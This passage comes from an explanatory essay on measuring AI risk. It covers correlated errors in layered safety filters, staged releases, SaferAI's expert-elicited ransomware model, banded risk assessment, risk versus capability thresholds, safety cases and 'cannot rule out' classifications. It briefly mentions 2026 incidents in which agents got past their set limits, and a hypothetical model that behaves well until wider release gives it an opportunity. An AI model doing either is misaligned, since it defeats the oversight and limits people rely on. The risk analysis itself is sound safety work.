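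The filters are often language models too, so they may share the main model's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing independently among three equally tempting wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

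These are exam questions, and agreeing on a wrong answer is not the same as missing the same harmful request. A safety case needs the share of one layer's misses that the next layer also misses. If each filter missed 60% of the harmful requests that got past the layer before it, the three layers together would let through about 1 in 280. The filters would reduce failures by less than a factor of three, whereas multiplying the separate rates predicts a factor of 10,000.

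A developer can measure this share more easily than a reactor engineer can. Showing that it is at most 1% takes 299 cases, as it does for two protection channels. If a model lets through 1 harmful request in 100, a developer can get that many cases from about 30,000 harmful requests, which can be generated and run quickly. But the result holds only for those requests, and an attacker will look for others that pass every layer. AI companies reported several incidents in 2026 in which agents got past the limits set for them.

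### Evidence from real use

After release, a developer can count failures in real use, which removes most of the doubt about whether the test prompts were realistic. Suppose a company first releases a model to 1% of its users, who send 10 million prompts a day. One day without a failure supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10 million, so a billion prompts the next day should produce no more than about 300 failures. The company can then widen the release in steps, as airlines do with a new type of aircraft, where the first few build a record for the rest of the fleet.

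This still depends on a monitor that recognises failures, and on the first users being typical. It also can't cover a model that behaves well until a wider release gives it an opportunity it didn't have before. And the company learns about failures only after they happen. It can correct an offensive reply and compensate a customer for a deleted file, but a failure that kills many people would be unacceptable even once.

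## Risk models and risk thresholds for advanced AI, from 2025

A developer can count offensive replies or deleted files, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. Researchers estimating the probability of large-scale harm have therefore returned to the reactor engineers' approach of splitting an accident into steps. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made one detailed attempt. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The researchers started with cybercrime because AI already contributes to it and its damage is fairly easy to express in dollars.

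### A ransomware attack in numbers

For each type of attack, the method estimates

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

Combining the possible attackers, targets and methods gives 560 scenarios, far too many to model. The researchers kept nine that were realistic, mostly common already, and likely to change if attackers used AI. In one, a criminal gang attacks a small business. The gang is in the middle of a five-level skill scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. It breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the firm's files and encrypts the originals. It then demands money both to restore the files and to keep the copies private.

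The gang has to complete every step to succeed. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They estimated the probability of each step given that the one before it succeeded, then multiplied these probabilities. A working version of the scenario includes these three estimates for a gang without AI help.

| Step | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
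|---|---|---|---|
| Run its own code on the firm's machines | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collect files worth a ransom | 75% | 90% | 95% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about a 32% chance of completing all three steps. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the 90% range for the product is roughly 7% to 55%. In their notes, the researchers call the source material for all three estimates weak.

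As an invented example, suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the damage rises to about $253 million, because 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5. Small increases in several factors can therefore matter as much as a large increase in one. Murray and colleagues found no single factor that consistently accounted for most of the increase across the nine scenarios.

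They also tested whether an outside reviewer would catch bad inputs. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, wrote plausible reasons for the new figures, and warned a cybersecurity expert that the scenario might contain false values. The expert questioned all three, but where they had raised the chance of running code from 50% to 85%, he called the estimates "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The test suggests that a warned reviewer can notice large errors, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice moderate errors in an ordinary review.

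### Fifty estimates from each of nine experts

The researchers then estimated how AI would change these numbers. They linked each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or fix. From each benchmark, they picked five tasks of increasing difficulty. They asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably do, and to estimate each factor for a gang using that system. The estimates apply to capability levels rather than particular models, so an analyst can reuse them when a new model comes out.

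The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which nuclear engineers and others use when data are scarce.

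The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. They disagreed more about quantities as the tasks became harder, so the estimates were least reliable for the most capable systems, which regulators most need to know about.

An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should probably also give a wide range. For each expert, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between distance from the group and width of range. It averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts disagreed with the group without being any less sure. One expert estimated that a factor was a third as large with AI help as without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

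Recruiting experts for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so a language model playing five cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

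### From estimates to a range

To combine the answers, a computer first fits a curve to each estimate. Then, many times over, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. The products form a distribution for the expected yearly damage.

Suppose eight of nine experts think AI would double the damage and the ninth expects it to rise a hundredfold. The median increase is twofold, but the average is nearly thirteenfold. The human estimates for ransomware were similarly skewed, with an average above the middle half of the results. A regulator who uses the average therefore relies heavily on the most alarming estimates, while one who uses the median mostly ignores them.

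In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated damage. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but the fall was also partly an artefact of how the method calculates averages. For a quantity with no natural upper limit, it uses

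average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

If the values without AI are 1, 2 and 15, the average is 4. If a simulated expert gives 1, 2.2 and 4 for a gang with AI, the average is 2.3. The most likely value rises by 10%, but the average falls by over 40% because the new range is narrower. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They hope that publishing numbers will help experts find where they disagree, and they think the results can help defenders decide which attacks to defend against first.

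The method's results are also hard to use as upper bounds. Murray and colleagues say the method could support claims such as 90% confidence that a model with a certain benchmark score will cause expected damage of more than $1 billion a year, which is a lower bound on the damage. To license a model, a regulator needs confidence that the damage will stay below some figure, and nine scenarios can't provide that for cybercrime as a whole.

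The range also describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not the possible losses in a particular year. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, but someone who knew that average exactly could still be unprepared for the disaster. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

### Bands instead of precise probabilities

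In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues proposed a different approach, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI, which gives less precise estimates but aims to cover more kinds of harm. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors start from features of the AI system instead of known attacks. They consider its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each feature could lead to harm, then work backwards from each harm to the features that would make it possible. They also consider harm from incompetence, which a list of attacks would leave out.

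Assessors then place each harm in bands for severity and likelihood, which they combine on a ten-level scale of risk. The severity bands run from marginal to globally catastrophic, and the likelihood bands span orders of magnitude. For likelihood, Murray and colleagues report the suggested formula as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0009, which falls in a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. An assessor with little evidence can defend that band more easily than a precise figure. Touzet and colleagues note that the British government's National Risk Register similarly uses broad categories to compare pandemics with cyberattacks.

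But bands don't remove the uncertainty in the inputs. If the assessor knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, or three bands. Near the edge of a band, a small change can also matter more than a large one. Raising the last probability from 0.1 to 0.12 moves the result into the next band, while cutting it to 0.02 leaves the band unchanged.

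A limit on each harm's probability band doesn't limit the total probability of harm either. If an assessment covers 200 harms and each has a probability just under 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one occurs could be almost 2%. Concorde's regulators dealt with this by assuming a maximum number of failure conditions, but nobody can be very confident in a similar assumption about a general-purpose AI system.

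Murray and colleagues consider the framework systematic but worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. Starting from the system's features still looks like a better way to find unprecedented harms than choosing scenarios mainly from past attacks. The scenario method is better for deciding which step of a known attack to block.

### What the modellers have not solved

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published a list of open problems, based partly on a workshop with 22 experts. One is how the inputs to a risk model depend on each other. Five uncertain inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

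Suppose a model multiplies ten uncertain quantities, and the 95th percentile of each is twice its median. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the 95th percentile of the product is about nine times its median. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is 1,024 times the median. The gap between these two figures would be smaller in practice, because some of the inputs are probabilities and can't exceed 1. SaferAI draws every value from one expert at a time, which accounts for an expert who is too optimistic throughout, but not for a mistake that all nine experts share.

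Any set of scenarios omits part of the risk, so workshop participants thought many current risk models might give only lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound may be enough for comparing safeguards, but setting a safety threshold requires an upper bound or a worst case.

The models are also hard to check. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, which the models are meant to help prevent. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of the damage differ. As more attackers use AI, it will become harder to find out what they could have done without it.

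Researchers can still test parts of a model. In an uplift study, for example, they give only some novices access to an AI system and compare how well the two groups do on a hacking task. The result can confirm or contradict an expert's estimate for that step. It can't show how many criminals will attack or how defenders will respond, a response most current models leave out.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. AI risk models have no record comparable to that of weather models, so analysts can't give more weight to the ones that have predicted best. Agreement between the models is reassuring only if they don't share experts, data or assumptions. Using a language model to simulate experts raises a related concern, because it would be helping to estimate the danger of systems much like itself.

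Risk models with very different estimates of total risk may still show that the same safeguard would help most. In that case, a developer can choose the safeguard without determining the total risk.

### The case for a maximum probability

Some researchers want regulators to state a maximum acceptable probability for each level of harm. Touzet and colleagues outline one such system, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The main argument for such limits is that a capability score doesn't show how dangerous a system is once its safeguards are in place. If a developer adds a filter, the regulator can use a limit on harm to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. Such limits also make the risks of AI comparable with those of aircraft and reactors.

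To use such a limit, a regulator has to divide it among scenarios. Suppose society will tolerate $1 billion a year in extra ransomware damage, and an analyst believes one modelled scenario represents 20% of the total. The limit for that scenario is then $200 million. If the scenario really represents only 5%, a model that just meets the limit could cause $4 billion in damage overall.

The main objection is that nobody can yet show whether a system meets such a limit, when estimates of total risk can differ by more than a factor of ten. Supporters can answer that aviation also set its target before anyone could show that a particular aircraft met it. But aircraft makers could combine the target with redundant parts and rules that no single failure may be catastrophic. Touzet and colleagues accept that current AI systems are too opaque for firm guarantees of that kind, and call for research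 into systems whose safety people can verify.

### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Most developers instead use capability thresholds. They commit to applying certain safeguards once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. The best argument for this approach is that a developer can test a model's abilities before release without having to guess how many criminals will use it. The developer also commits to a response before it knows which model will reach the threshold.

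Critics reply that a capability is only a source of risk. Two abilities that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A threshold such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons is also too vague to enforce consistently. Every capability threshold implies a judgement about acceptable risk, even if the developer never states it.

The two approaches can work together, because SaferAI's method links benchmark tasks to expected damage. In an invented example, a regulator allows $300 million in extra damage a year, and two experts disagree about the danger.

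| Hardest task the AI system can do | Less worried expert | More worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $40 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $150 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $800 million |
| 4 | $150 million | $4 billion |
| 5 | $400 million | $20 billion |

The experts' estimates of the damage at task 5 differ by a factor of 50, but their thresholds are only two tasks apart. The more worried expert would set the threshold at task 3 and the less worried one at task 5. A cautious regulator could choose task 3 without deciding whose estimate is right. This works as long as damage rises steeply with capability and the benchmark keeps measuring the relevant skills.

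### Whether the numbers do more harm than good

A third group would rather give no probability than invent one. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were sceptical of detailed models built on poor data, which can give a false sense of accuracy. People could easily repeat a probability for an AI catastrophe as if it were a finding, as they did with the NASA managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. A developer also has a reason to prefer the experts and assumptions that produce a low number, as a bank does when choosing its VaR model.

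Murray and colleagues reply that words such as "significantly" rest on the same guesses but are much harder to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modellers have to reconsider their inputs. This is a good argument where harm is frequent enough to measure, as with ransomware. Even there, AI systems and crime change at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused a rise or fall. For a catastrophe with an estimated yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, ten years without one would provide almost no evidence for or against the estimate.

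Current risk estimates therefore seem useful for comparing safeguards, and perhaps for choosing capability thresholds, where a tenfold error may not change the decision. They are not accurate enough to justify releasing a dangerous system whose calculated risk falls just below a limit.

### What developers and regulators require now

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers signed a set of safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks that set out their thresholds and safeguards. Jackson and colleagues find these thresholds largely qualitative or based on capabilities. In such a framework, a company commits to certain actions at each capability level without specifying what probability of disaster it is willing to accept.

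California's 2025 law on frontier AI is more specific about harm. Jackson and colleagues summarise it as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must assess these risks and publish the results. The law therefore sets a numerical threshold for severity but requires only that the contribution to harm be plausible, without specifying a probability.

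The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Their methods should be "state of the art", but the code doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. Under the code, developers should also set criteria for accepting a risk and leave a safety margin.

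The engineer with the 15-tonne beam could express a margin in tonnes, but a developer with a capability threshold has to choose another unit, such as the number of benchmark tasks between the model and the threshold. Suppose the developer in the two-expert example has adopted the less worried expert's threshold at task 5. If the more worried expert is right, the developer would need a margin of at least two tasks.

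In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to include safety cases in their frameworks. A developer making a safety case must explain why its tests and safeguards are sufficient, rather than only list test scores.

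Small doubts add up in a safety case, as they did in the 30-step argument about the collider. If a case depends on 20 independent claims, and the developer is 99% confident in each, it can be only about 82% confident that all 20 are true.

A safety case for more training is also difficult because it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. Tests of the current version can't show what the next one will be able to do. SaferAI's method lets experts estimate the risk at capability levels that no system has reached, but they are less certain about those levels.

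### "We cannot rule out"

Developers sometimes have to classify a model before anyone can agree on a probability. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "critical" level of cyber capability (Reuters, "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra", August 2026). OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

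This is a worst-case judgement over two possibilities, that the model has reached the critical level or that it hasn't. The developer acts as if the more dangerous one is true until the evidence rules it out. This requires no prior, no estimate of the damage and no agreement among experts, so the developer can act quickly. It also leaves the developer to show that the model is below the critical level, since a developer that has done little testing has little basis for ruling out the more dangerous possibility.

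The disadvantage is that the phrase covers very different levels of risk. Suppose a model at the critical level has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster. A model with a 5% chance of being at that level then adds 1 in 2,000 to the probability of disaster, and a model with a 90% chance adds about 1 in 110. Both would get the same classification, although the second adds 18 times as much risk.

Without a number, nobody can add up the risks from several models or calculate whether the new controls have reduced the danger enough. Such classifications are also hard to check afterwards, because caution may have been justified even if the model turns out to be harmless. And if developers eventually can't rule out the critical level for any new model, the classification will no longer help them decide which models need the most protection.

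The meaning of "rule out" also depends on the tests. Suppose a model at the critical level would succeed in 10% of attempts at a difficult attack. Such a model would still have a 12% chance of failing 20 independent attempts in a row. It takes 29 failures to bring that chance below 5%. One developer might consider 20 failures enough while another would keep testing, and both could say their standard is to "rule out" the critical level.

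A developer could remove much of this ambiguity without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It could state the success rate it would expect from a model at the critical level, the number of test attempts it ran, and the highest chance of missing such a model that it would accept when ruling the level out. Outsiders could then check the error rate, provided the model performed as well as it could in the tests.
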